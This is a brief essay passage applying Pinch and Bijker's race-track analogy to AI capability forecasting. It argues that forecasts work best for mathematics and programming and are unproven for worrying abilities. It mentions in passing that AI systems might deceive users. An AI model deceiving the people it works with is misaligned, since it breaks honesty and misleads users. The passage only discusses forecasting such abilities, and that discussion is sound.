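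Pinch and Bijker's doubt about the race track also applies to forecasting. The best forecasts so far are for mathematics and programming, which suit forecasting methods as a smooth track suits a racing bicycle. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can predict the abilities that worried people in 2022, such as deceiving a user.
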